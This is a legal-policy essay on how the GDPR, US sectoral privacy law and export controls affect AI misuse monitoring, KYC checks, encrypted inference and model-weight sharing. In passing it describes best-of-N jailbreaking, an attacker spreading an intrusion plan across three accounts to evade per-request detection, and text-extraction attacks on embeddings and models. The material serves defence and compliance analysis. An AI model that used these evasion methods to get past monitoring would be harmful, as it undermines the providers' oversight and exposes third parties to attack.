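# How data protection law shapes the feasibility of technical AI safety controls

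## The safety controls and the laws that bear on them

Companies that run large AI models use technical controls to keep people from misusing the models. Most of these controls depend on information about people, such as what a customer typed, who the customer is, and which accounts seem to belong to the same person. Data protection law governs what organisations may do with this information. The main data protection law in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The United States regulates data protection by sector and by state. Export control law, which is older, restricts who may receive certain technology.

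Suppose doctors at a French hospital use an AI model to draft discharge letters. A US company, the provider, runs the model and sells access to it. The doctors' prompts (the text they send to the model) name patients and describe their illnesses. A small software firm uses the same model to write and repair code, and its developers sometimes paste in a customer record to illustrate a bug. An attacker is also using the model to prepare to break into another company's computer systems. The attacker has opened two accounts under false names and stolen the login for a third from the software firm. They spread the work across the three accounts so that each one, viewed alone, seems to contain ordinary programming questions.

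### Four controls

Usage logging means keeping prompts, outputs and account details so that someone can find or investigate misuse. It is the obvious defence against an attacker who splits the work across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, a help page from the US company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a person sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. A single request doesn't reveal that pattern. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) concedes that some serious risks may show up only across several interactions. OpenAI has commercial reasons to play this down, because it promises eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR), meaning that it does not store their prompts and outputs after answering. The two companies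 disagree about who has to hold the logs, and for how long.

Providers can log more than prompts. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) lists the time and network address of each request, its content, the response, by-products of the computation, and profiles that the provider derives from all of these. A provider can use such profiles to compare an account with its own past activity or with other customers, and examine unusual accounts more closely. Some of this takes almost no extra work, since providers bill by the request and so already count requests. A provider can spot a sudden jump in volume without any prompt text, but it probably needs the text to work out that three accounts are pursuing the same break-in.

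A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies who a customer is, before or while the provider gives access. Banks have long used these checks to keep out money launderers. An AI provider would use them to keep the most dangerous abilities away from anonymous buyers, and to make it harder for people whose accounts were closed to return under another name. The check requires names, addresses, company registrations and payment details, and sometimes an identity document and a photograph of the holder's face. The hospital would pass easily. The attacker's two false identities might fail. The stolen login would still work, because the provider checked the software firm, not the person using its account.

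Encrypted inference protects a customer's data from the provider that runs the model. Inference is the step at which a model turns an input into an output, and encryption lets the provider perform it on input that its staff, or even its software, cannot read. One method uses a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. Another computes on encrypted data and returns an answer that the customer decrypts. The aim is to keep the data from being exposed by a curious employee, an intruder in the provider's network or a court order. A hospital has good reason to want this protection, but it hides an attacker's prompts as well as the doctors', and so removes the text that usage logging depends on. Designers may be able to put a detector inside the protected area and release only a safety signal, a short alert that gives perhaps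 a category and a severity but none of the underlying text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes such a signal in a system that OpenAI was testing with early customers in August 2026.

Shared model governance covers technical or legal arrangements under which no single party can use or change a model alone. It is meant to prevent a thief from copying the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), or an insider or government from using a powerful model for its own ends. Partners can each hold a fragment of the weights and compute jointly, or each hold a key so that, say, three out of five must agree before anyone changes the model. They can also sign a contract. These arrangements need little information about customers, and the records they require are mostly of who approved what. Data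 protection law still matters if the weights contain personal data, a possibility Javadi and colleagues raise when discussing attacks that reconstruct training data from a model.

### The working parts of the GDPR

Article 4 of the GDPR (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Account names and network addresses can qualify. "Processing" is just as broad and includes storing, reading, sharing and erasing a log. The GDPR therefore protects the hospital's patients and the developer who pasted in the bug. It can also protect the attacker, because the definition doesn't exclude suspects. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition so that data which could identify someone would not always count as personal. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital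 Omnibus negotiating stance*, the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the current wording, and the European Parliament had yet to settle its position.

An organisation's duties under data protection law depend on its role. A controller decides why and how to process personal data and bears the main legal duties, while a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. *The Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter on data protection, treats an organisation that deploys someone else's AI system as in effect the controller. On that reading, the hospital is the controller for its discharge letters and the provider is a processor. If the provider also keeps the prompts to look for attackers, it has chosen that purpose itself, and Javadi and colleagues conclude that it is likely to be a controller for that monitoring. The provider can therefore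 be both a processor and a controller for the same prompt, with different duties in each role.

Article 5 lays down principles for all processing, and several apply directly to safety controls. Purpose limitation requires the controller to collect data for specified purposes and not reuse them in incompatible ways, so a provider that keeps logs to catch attackers cannot then pass them to its sales team. Data minimisation limits the controller to the data its purpose requires, and storage limitation allows it to keep them in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. The security principle requires protection against unauthorised access and accidental loss. Accountability requires the controller to be able to demonstrate compliance with all the other principles.

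Misuse detection is in tension with data minimisation. Javadi and colleagues propose, in part, a search for patterns that nobody foresaw, and a provider that does not yet know what it is looking for will have trouble showing which data it needs. Security is a reason both to keep logs and to limit them, because logs help to expose a stolen login but a large store of old prompts is also a target for theft.

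Every act of processing needs a legal basis as well, one of six grounds in Article 6:

- the person's consent
- a contract with that person
- a legal obligation on the controller
- the protection of someone's vital interests
- a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority
- legitimate interests, which requires a lawful interest, necessity, and a balance against the person's rights

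Consent is a poor legal basis for catching attackers, because they will not give it and could withdraw it at any time if they did. The legal obligation basis requires an obligation under EU or member state law, so an American statute cannot supply it. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when they perform their own tasks, which probably rules out that basis for patient care at a public hospital, though not at a private provider.

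Article 9 also prohibits processing special category data, which includes data on matters such as health, religion, politics and sexuality, and biometric data used to identify a person. A face match during a KYC check can fall under this prohibition. There are ten exceptions, including explicit consent, medical care under a duty of professional secrecy, and substantial public interest on the basis of EU or national law. The medical care exception fits the doctors' letters, but it is hard to see how it covers searching the same text for a hacker.

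Article 35 requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The controller must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures to address them. Large-scale processing of special category data always requires an assessment, so a provider that wants to log the prompts of many hospitals for its own purposes should expect to need one. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the supervisory authority (the national data protection regulator). If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice and may take six more. This process may delay the launch of a new detector.

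The GDPR can apply to American providers. It covers processing in the context of an EU establishment's activities, wherever the processing takes place. It also covers companies without an EU establishment if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Such a company might therefore come under the GDPR by monitoring users in the EU for misuse. Fines for breaching the basic principles, including those on legal bases and special category data, run up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €400 million. The maximum for failing to carry out a required impact assessment is lower, at €10 million or 2% of turnover, again whichever is higher.

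### American privacy law and export control

The United States has no single statute as broad as the GDPR. Congress has legislated by sector, with the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) for health care, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act for financial firms and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act for online services that collect data from children under 13. States add their own laws, of which California's are the best known. The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis before it processes personal data, whereas a company in the United States may generally use data unless a rule forbids it. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company for breaking its own privacy promises. If the hospital were in Ohio, HIPAA would apply to it, and would reach the provider through a contract called a business associate agreement. Anthropic offers such agreements and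 specifies which configurations may use its most capable models under them. If the software firm were also in the United States, its prompts might fall under no privacy statute.

Export control laws require permission to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places or people. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs the main system for items with both civilian and military uses, and the EU has its own regulation for them. Emailing controlled technology abroad can be an export, and under American rules so can showing it to a foreign national inside the country. Whether permission is needed depends on what the item is, where it goes, who receives it and what they will do with it, regardless of whether personal data are involved. Providers therefore have a reason to collect more information about their customers, such as location, ownership or nationality, while the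 GDPR gives them a reason to collect less. Partners who share control of a model may need a licence to put a fragment of its weights on a foreign server.

### Feasible in three senses

A safety control can be feasible in three senses: lawful, technically workable, and acceptable to customers who have legal duties of their own. A lawful control can still fail technically because it is too slow or too easy to evade, and these customers may refuse a control that is lawful and works well.

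Acceptability is the easiest of these to overlook. Javadi and colleagues guessed in 2020 that customers might not tolerate monitoring because their work is commercially sensitive. Something close to this happened in 2026, when Anthropic began to require retention of prompts for its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses generally understood the security reason, but many of them, especially in regulated industries, found the models difficult to use on those terms. A company that lets another vendor store sensitive data has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so they want their own cleared staff to review anything suspicious. Anthropic was announcing a product that answers these complaints, and it does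 not say how many customers stayed away, so the announcement is weaker evidence of how common the objections are than of what they are.

Lawfulness can differ between two customers of the same model. Suppose the hospital's contract obliges the provider to delete each prompt after answering, but the provider's security staff keep copies to look for the attacker. Article 29 forbids this, since a processor may handle personal data only on the controller's instructions unless EU or member state law requires otherwise. Under Article 28(10), the provider also becomes a controller for the copies, because it has chosen its own purpose. It then needs an exception under Article 9, because the copies contain diagnoses. Javadi and colleagues think explicit consent is probably the only exception available. The provider would need that consent from patients it has never met, and it could identify them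 only by reading the prompts, which is the processing it needs consent for. Javadi and colleagues discuss this only briefly and cite no court or regulator on the point, but they say that a statute requiring monitoring, with proper safeguards, could make the exception for substantial public interest available.

The software firm's account is an easier case. Its prompts are mostly code, with some names and email addresses, and the provider can plausibly claim a legitimate interest in finding out who stole the firm's login. The law then permits logging, but the provider must need the logs, weigh its interest against the rights of the developers and anyone whose data appears in a pasted record, and limit who sees the data and for how long. Anthropic says it restricts access to its own logs to a small set of approved reviewers, uses tools that prevent copying, and records every access in a log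 that reviewers cannot alter.

If the hospital builds the model into a system that decides which emergency patients doctors see first, it must monitor that system. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, classes that use as high-risk. The textbook chapter *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System* explains that Article 26(5) requires an organisation that deploys a high-risk system to monitor its operation, following the supplier's instructions, and to report serious incidents to the supplier. The duty's starting date may depend on amendments to the Act, on which EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Truth on the Market, 2026). The duty falls on the hospital and concerns how the triage system performs, so it does not authorise the provider to read the hospital's prompts in search of an attacker.

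## When prompts, safety signals and model weights are personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data. If a provider can remove enough from a log or an alert that it no longer relates to an identifiable person, the GDPR doesn't limit how long the provider keeps the result or who receives it. Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the GDPR's articles, sets out the test for identifiability. A person is identifiable if the controller or someone else could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used", taking into account cost, time and the available technology. To be personal data, the information must also relate to that person through its content, purpose or effect.

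### Two judgments on identifiability

Patrick Breyer sued Germany to stop federal websites from storing visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet. The sites logged each visitor's address with the time, the page and any search terms, to prevent attacks and help prosecute attackers. An AI provider's usage logs are similar. Breyer's address was dynamic, meaning it changed with each connection, and only his internet company could match it to his name.

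In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that data can be personal for an organisation that doesn't itself have all the information needed to identify someone. The test was whether the website operator had a realistic way to combine the IP addresses in its log with the internet company's records. It would have none if the law prohibited this or if identification took disproportionate effort. German law didn't let the internet company give the operator a name directly, but after a cyberattack the operator could apparently ask the authorities to obtain it. The Court held that a legal route of this kind makes the address personal data for the operator. An AI provider that logs IP addresses to pursue attackers is in the same position wherever national law offers a similar route.

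The Court returned to the test in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they were due compensation. It sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a code that only the SRB could match to a name. Some respondents complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions under a regulation with the same definition of personal data as the GDPR, agreed. The SRB replied that the comments weren't personal data for Deloitte.

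The Court accepted that the same data can be personal for one holder but not another. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key to the codes. They might not be for Deloitte, provided that it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters another way, such as by cross-checking the comments with other data. But if a holder passes coded data to someone who can identify the people concerned, the data are personal for that recipient and, indirectly, for the holder.

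The SRB still lost on its duty to inform. When it collected people's comments, it had to tell them who would receive the comments, which were personal data for the SRB at that time. Whether Deloitte could later identify anyone from the comments made no difference. A provider that sends coded logs to an outside analyst should therefore name the analyst, or at least that type of recipient, in its privacy notice, even if the analyst can't identify anyone.

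The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national regulators sit, had supported the EDPS in court. Its draft *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) was similarly strict. According to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines* (2025), the draft treats pseudonymised data as personal data if anyone could use additional information to attribute them to an individual. This is hard to reconcile with the later judgment. The consultation on the draft has closed, and in February 2026 the EDPB was still working on a final version, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

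A more recent draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopts the Court's approach. Consultation on it ended on 30 October 2026, so the details may change. Under the draft, the chance of identification must be insignificant in reality, but it need not be zero. The EDPB also treats people as identified if someone can distinguish them from others and treat them differently, even without learning their names. It warns against assuming that a holder has no motive to identify anyone, because motives change and people make mistakes.

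### Prompts and account scores

When a doctor asks the model to summarise a named patient's stay, the prompt is personal data for both the hospital and the provider. Removing the name may not change this, because a letter about a trapeze artist who fell in Lyon last Tuesday probably still describes only one person. While the provider acts as the hospital's processor, it cannot argue that it doesn't know who the patient is, because the EDPB judges a processor's data from the controller's perspective, and the hospital knows the patient. If the provider keeps a copy for its own search for attackers, whether that copy is personal data depends on the provider's own means of identifying the patient, including the account details, the rest of the text and an ordinary web search.

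The account details link each of the software firm's prompts to a developer and show what that developer was working on. Without those details, much of the code might be anonymous. But some prompts would still contain pasted customer records, and the EDPB treats a mixed dataset as personal data unless the holder handles the parts separately. To separate them, the provider would first have to search for the customer records, which is itself processing of personal data.

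Before analysts look at accounts, a provider may replace each account number with a hash. A hash function turns an input into a random-looking string, and always gives the same string for the same input. The function is hard to reverse, but an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so anyone who knows the function can hash them all on an ordinary computer and look up the match. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

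Suppose the provider stores a keyed hash beside a misuse score of 0.92. The record is personal data for the provider, which has the key and the list of accounts and calculated the score to decide how to treat the account holder. Whether it is also personal data for a recipient depends largely on what the recipient can do with it. In one of the EDPB's examples, several websites send an advertising company a pseudonym computed from each visitor's device, with no names or IP addresses. The data are personal for the company too, because it uses the pseudonyms to recognise visitors across the sites and choose their adverts. The same reasoning would apply to a shared blocklist of hashed accounts, which is useful only if the recipient can recognise someone and refuse them service. A university that studies how often misuse recurs does not need to recognise anyone. If it receives randomly coded scores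 and cannot obtain the key or match the records to anyone, the scores may be anonymous for the university.

Some accounts belong to companies, which are not natural persons, but a score on such an account can still relate to an employee through its effect. If an attacker uses a developer's stolen login, the developer may lose access or have to answer an employer's questions because of a score based on the attacker's activity.

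### Embeddings and usage summaries

An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A provider can use embeddings to notice that three accounts are asking about the same target without anyone reading the prompts. Embeddings may not be anonymous, even though nobody can read one by looking at it, because software can sometimes recover the original text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) describes a program that guesses the text behind an embedding, embeds the guess, compares the two lists and corrects the guess, repeatedly. The program recovered 92% of 32-token passages (roughly two dozen words) exactly, and it recovered full names from embedded clinical notes. Exact recovery was much rarer for longer passages.

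An embedding of a patient's letter is therefore personal data for a provider that can reverse it or link it to the original. A recipient without the account details may also be able to reverse it, if the embedding model is on sale to the public. The recipient doesn't need the skill to do this itself, because the EDPB counts techniques that the recipient could easily hire someone to carry out.

Summaries of many conversations are more likely to be anonymous. The EDPB proposes checking whether any record is unique to one person, whether someone could link the data to other data about the same person, and whether someone could infer something specific and meaningful about an individual. If the answer to all three is no, the data are anonymous. A yes to any of them means the data need further analysis, though they may still be anonymous.

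Clio, a system that Anthropic described in December 2024, produces summaries of this kind. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then embeds the summaries and groups similar ones, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations and runs a further automated check for private information. An analyst might learn that several thousand conversations were about debugging web forms.

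That line is probably anonymous to an outsider who sees nothing else. But outsiders can sometimes combine totals to work out one person's figure. In an example from the EDPB, a company's six engineers together earn €550,000, and five of them form a team that earns €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000. If the provider published the hospital's usage both with and without a department that had only one doctor, a reader could work out that doctor's usage the same way.

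The conversations that go into the summary are still personal data while the provider holds them. Anonymising them counts as processing, so it needs a legal basis, and an exception under Article 9 if they contain diagnoses. Anthropic has also used Clio to find a network of accounts generating spam for search engines, which it then removed. This meant tracing a group back to its accounts, and a list of accounts is personal data if it relates to identifiable people. The minimum group size also limits what a provider can catch this way, because a threshold that protects a patient with a rare illness will also hide a break-in spread over three accounts.

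### Safety signals

A bare safety signal, such as "cyber intrusion, high", is anonymous for practically everyone, but nobody can act on it because it doesn't identify the account to examine. If the provider adds an account number, the signal is personal data for the same reasons as the hashed score. If the provider adds only the customer's name and the time, it may know that one of the hospital's 2,000 staff sent a suspicious prompt, but not which one. The hospital can find the person by comparing the time with its login records, so the signal is personal data for the hospital.

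The signal probably becomes personal data for the provider too, under the rule in *EDPS v SRB* about passing data to someone who can identify the person. The provider sends it to the hospital so that the hospital can do this. The provider should therefore expect to need a legal basis for sending the signal, however little it contains. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that can show it is unable to identify the person is exempt from some duties, such as answering access requests, unless the person supplies the information needed to identify them. The short format also helps the provider comply with data minimisation, since a category and a time reveal far less than the prompt.

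### Model weights

People disagree about whether a model's weights, which are numbers, contain personal data from the training text. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, the EDPB decided that regulators must assess each model separately. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in those data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model or obtain them through prompts, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use. Developers need documents to support a claim of anonymity, such as records of how they filtered the training data and how the model withstood attacks.

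The Hamburg data protection authority had argued the opposite in a July 2024 discussion paper, which concluded that large language models store no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and adjusts the weights to capture statistical relations between them. No weight refers to a particular patient the way an IP address refers to a particular connection. A correct statement about someone in the output doesn't prove that the model stored it, because the model may have assembled it from general patterns. The authority also argued that extracting training data may take disproportionate effort. On this view, the GDPR covers training, prompts and outputs, but storing the weights is not processing of personal data.

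The argument from tokens is the weaker part of the Hamburg case. An encrypted file contains no legible names, but it can still be personal data for someone who can decrypt it. Some evidence also counts against the argument from effort. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 passages that the model had memorised word for word. Some contained real people's contact details. Developers have since worked to reduce memorisation, so this result from an older model doesn't settle the matter for current ones.

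The EDPB's 2026 draft includes a way to distinguish stored information from general patterns. It compares two models produced by the same process, one from the original data and one from the same data without anything about one patient. If someone can infer the patient's diagnosis equally well from both models, the inference comes from patterns in the wider population. If the inference works only with the first model, it relies on the patient's own data. Nobody will retrain a large model once for each person in its training data, so developers have to rely on smaller experiments and attempted attacks. Where developers can neither trace an inference nor make the comparison, the EDPB accepts evidence that someone could have drawn the same inference from general knowledge. This test is likely to be hardest to pass for a model that the hospital has trained further on its own discharge letters.

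The disagreement affects providers that want to give weights to outside evaluators, such as research groups that test models for dangerous abilities. On the Hamburg view, sharing the weights discloses no personal data, and the evaluator's duties cover only its prompts and the outputs. On the EDPB's view, the provider must either show that the model is anonymous for the evaluator or treat sharing the weights as a disclosure, which means having a legal basis, taking security measures and informing the people concerned. An evaluator that designs its own tests is probably a controller, while one that only runs the provider's tests is a processor, in which case the EDPB would assess whether the weights are anonymous from the provider's perspective.

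A contract that forbids the evaluator to extract training data will not be enough to make the model anonymous. In the 2026 draft, the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as a prohibition by law and accepts it only as a supplement to technical measures. An evaluator with the full weights also has better means of extracting data than an ordinary customer, and the provider may have hired it to try. The same model could therefore be anonymous for a customer who uses it through a filtered interface and personal data for the evaluator. Evaluators could instead work through an interface on the provider's own machines. This would keep the weights in place, but it would limit what evaluators can examine, and the outputs might still contain personal data.

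### The attempt to redefine personal data

The European Commission tried to write the relative approach into the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that was proposed on 19 November 2025 and also covers reliance on legitimate interests for AI. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains that pseudonymised data would no longer be personal data for an entity without the means to identify the person. Under the Commission's definition, data would not become personal for their holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. This goes further than *EDPS v SRB*. It would help a provider that sends safety signals to customers, because the provider could treat a signal as anonymous in its own hands even if the hospital could trace it to a member of staff.

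The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion in February 2026. They argued that a definition should state what personal data is, "instead of what it is not", and that the Commission's wording would probably increase legal uncertainty. They also objected to letting the Commission decide, through secondary rules, which data stop being personal after pseudonymisation, arguing that this would let it affect the scope of data protection law itself. White reports that the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, thought the proposal would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

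The member states sided with the regulators. Their first compromise text deleted the new definition and the article on pseudonymisation, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*. A Council of the European Union working paper proposed a new Article 29a instead. The article would move part of the identifiability test from the recitals into the GDPR's binding articles and require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents people other than the controller from identifying someone.

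On 21 October 2026 the Council announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). In June, Mikolaj Barczentewicz had complained in Truth on the Market that the Council was giving more interpretive power to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. Article 29a partly supports this complaint, since the EDPB would write the criteria, although it would still have to follow the Court.

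The European Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal. In *Ranking* (2026), the campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members had tabled to the parts on the GDPR and online privacy. The Parliament had not yet agreed its position when the Council announced its own, and negotiations cannot begin until the Parliament does so. In the meantime, the existing definition of personal data applies, as the Court interpreted it in 2025.

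## Legal grounds for monitoring how people use a model

Most prompts are personal data for the provider, so searching them for misuse requires a legal basis. The controller, which may be the provider or its customer, must establish that basis.

### Who is the controller

A provider becomes a controller when it sets its own purposes, so its role at the hospital depends on what the monitoring is for. If the hospital instructs the provider to watch for logins from unusual places, to stop anyone from reading patients' letters with a doctor's stolen password, the purpose is the hospital's and the provider remains a processor. Article 32 fits this reading because it requires both processors and controllers to keep data secure.

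Suppose the provider also runs the hospital's prompts through a detector for people planning break-ins elsewhere. This does little for the security of the hospital's records. The provider chose the purpose and the detector, and would do the same for any other customer, so it is the controller. Calling it a processor in the contract doesn't change this, because the roles depend on who actually makes the decisions. A standard clause in which every customer "instructs" the provider to look for misuse probably doesn't change it either. If the hospital and the provider designed the detector together for a shared purpose, they might be joint controllers, who must agree how to divide their duties.

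The hospital is then disclosing patients' data to another organisation for that organisation's purposes, so it needs a legal basis for the disclosure and has to tell patients about it. A public hospital can't rely on legitimate interests for its own tasks, so it would have to argue that helping an American company catch hackers is part of its public task. The software firm can at least cite its own interest in using a service that attackers haven't taken over.

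### The interest in stopping misuse

A private provider acting as controller will usually rely on legitimate interests. It must then show that its interest is lawful, that the monitoring is necessary for that interest, and that the interest is not outweighed by the rights and interests of the people whose data it processes. The interest can be the provider's own or a third party's, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft about training data.

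Providers' interests in stopping misuse include protecting their reputation, enforcing their terms of service and preventing theft of their models, as Javadi and colleagues note. A commercial interest can qualify as a legitimate interest if it is lawful, as the Court of Justice held in *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024), a case about a tennis association that sold its members' data to sponsors.

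For logs, the closest precedent is the second ruling in *Breyer*. German law, as the national courts mostly read it, let website operators keep visitors' data without consent only as far as they needed it to provide the service and charge for it. They could not store the data after a visit ended just to keep their sites running in general. The Court held that operators might have a legitimate interest in keeping their sites running, and that national law could not exclude that interest in advance without allowing the competing interests to be weighed in each case. The ruling concerned the GDPR's predecessor, which had a very similar legal basis.

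Recital 49 of the GDPR recognises a legitimate interest in network and information security, to the extent that the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Its examples include preventing unauthorised access and stopping the distribution of malicious code. The recital fits an attacker's use of a stolen login well, but fits the attacker's larger plan less well, because the intended victim is another company and the provider's own servers are running normally.

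*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) makes that gap important. The German competition authority had forbidden Meta to combine users' data from different services and websites without their consent, and Meta defended the practice on several grounds. The Court accepted that network security could be a legitimate interest, but the German court would have to check whether Meta really needed data from outside Facebook for it. Meta also argued that it needed to share information with law enforcement agencies to prevent, detect and prosecute crimes. The Court held that this could not, in principle, be a private company's own legitimate interest, because it was unrelated to the company's economic and commercial activity. A company could process data for this purpose if the law obliged it to.

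A provider can argue that preventing harm by its own product is more closely connected to its business than general help for the police. An attacker who uses the model to cause harm breaches the provider's terms, and the provider may lose customers or face claims if the attack succeeds. However, Meta could also have described crime prevention as keeping criminals off its own network, and the ruling would mean very little if a change of wording were enough. How the provider uses the data is probably better evidence than how it words its purpose. Using logs to close accounts and repair safeguards fits the argument, but keeping them mainly in case the police ask for them does not.

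The provider can also rely on the interests of the company under attack, since this legal basis extends to third parties. In *Rīgas satiksme* (2017), a taxi passenger opened a door and scratched a trolleybus, and the Court had no doubt that the trolleybus company had a legitimate interest in learning the passenger's identity so that it could sue. A future victim of hacking is harder to identify, but in *TK v Asociația de Proprietari* (2019), a case about cameras in a Romanian apartment building, the Court did not insist that someone must already have suffered harm, though it did require the interest to be present rather than hypothetical.

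European regulators have accepted a similar argument for online platforms. Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, intermediaries don't lose their liability protection merely because they search for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. According to DOT Europe, an internet industry association, the EDPB's 2025 draft guidance considered legitimate interests the most appropriate legal basis for such searches. The EDPB (2026) reports that respondents to its consultation supported this position. The guidance postdates the Meta ruling, so the EDPB evidently does not think that the ruling prevents all private detection of crime. The guidance is only an analogy for AI, because it is unclear whether a company that generates answers counts as an intermediary. Javadi and colleagues raised that doubt in 2020 under the older liability rules,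 and suggested that providers might prefer to "play dumb".

### Necessity

Monitoring is necessary only if the provider could not reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. In the apartment building case, the residents had already tried an intercom and magnetic entry cards, but burglars and vandals still got in, which counted in favour of the cameras. But the Court told the Romanian court to consider whether running the cameras only at night, or blurring part of the picture, would be enough.

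A provider should also be able to explain why it isn't enough to count requests, or to scan each prompt automatically and then discard it. The best reason is that these methods would miss the attacker with three accounts, whose individual requests look harmless. To connect those requests, the provider has to keep some information about earlier ones, though not necessarily their full text. It could keep a misuse score for every prompt and store text only when the scores are high. It could also let a person read the text only after an automated system has found a pattern.

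OpenAI's test of a zero-retention safety system makes necessity harder to show for providers that store everything. Other providers will struggle to justify keeping their logs if the system detects attacks spread over many requests as reliably as monitoring based on stored prompts. If it misses a large share of those attacks, it isn't an equally effective alternative, and the logs may still be necessary. Necessity is judged against the means reasonably available, so a provider has to repeat the comparison as detectors improve.

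When *Breyer* returned to Germany, the Federal Court of Justice sent the case back to a lower court in 2017 to establish whether the government needed to keep visitors' IP addresses. The government had said that it did not store them on many of its sites, because those sites faced no pressure from attackers. An AI provider may therefore have to justify its logs separately for each service. This will be easier for a model that can exploit software flaws than for one that only translates menus.

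### The balance

The last condition concerns the interests of the people whose data the provider processes. Attackers have rights too, but their interest in hiding a break-in carries very little weight. Most of the people in the logs have done nothing wrong, and the provider has to justify searching their data as well. Their reasonable expectations, the sensitivity of the data and the scale of the monitoring all matter. In the Meta case, the Court gave weight to how the company tracked so much of its users' online activity that they might feel constantly watched. Preventing a serious attack is a stronger reason for monitoring than advertising, which was the purpose in that case, but people also tell chatbots things they wouldn't put on Facebook.

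The software firm's developers use the model at work, and a clear notice can lead them to expect security checks. If the provider automates its searches and restricts human review, it has a good chance of passing the legitimate interests balancing test. The EDPB's web scraping draft also counts in the controller's favour technical and organisational measures that reduce the risks. A person whose record a developer pasted into a prompt has a stronger complaint because they never saw the notice.

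The hospital's patients are in the same position, and the prompts describe their illnesses. They can object under Article 21, and the provider must then stop processing their data unless it has compelling grounds or needs the data for legal claims. An attacker's objection is unlikely to succeed, but a patient might have a good case. To act on it, the provider would first have to search the hospital's prompts further to find that patient's letter.

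The balance may also differ by type of misuse. Detecting attacks on hospitals is a stronger reason for monitoring than detecting rude messages or competitors testing the service. A provider that uses one system for all of these should assess each purpose separately, because the most serious purpose cannot justify the others.

### Monitoring duties in the AI Act

A legal obligation would give the provider a firmer legal basis, because it would no longer have to show that its users' rights do not override its interests, and users could not object under Article 21. But an obligation to control a risk does not always require collecting data about people. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, said in a 2014 opinion that the law must be clear enough about the processing it requires and must not leave the controller too much discretion over how to comply. ODO 24's *DSA and GDPR*,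 a commentary on the guidance for platforms, similarly reports that the obligations should be clear, precise and predictable.

The AI Act contains several duties that could qualify. Its high-risk duties apply later than planned because of the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Adds Fines Beyond GDPR's Ceiling*, identifies the Omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for most high-risk systems. According to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, while the duties for general-purpose models keep their original dates.

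| Provision | Duty | Applies from | Legal basis for misuse logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Developers build automatic event logging into high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | No, it is a design requirement |
| Article 19 | Developers keep those logs if they control them | The same dates | Yes, for the logged events |
| Article 26(6) | Organisations using high-risk systems keep the logs they control | The same dates | Yes, for the logged events |
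| Article 72 | Developers collect and analyse data on how high-risk systems perform | In practice, the same dates | Only where misuse affects performance or compliance |
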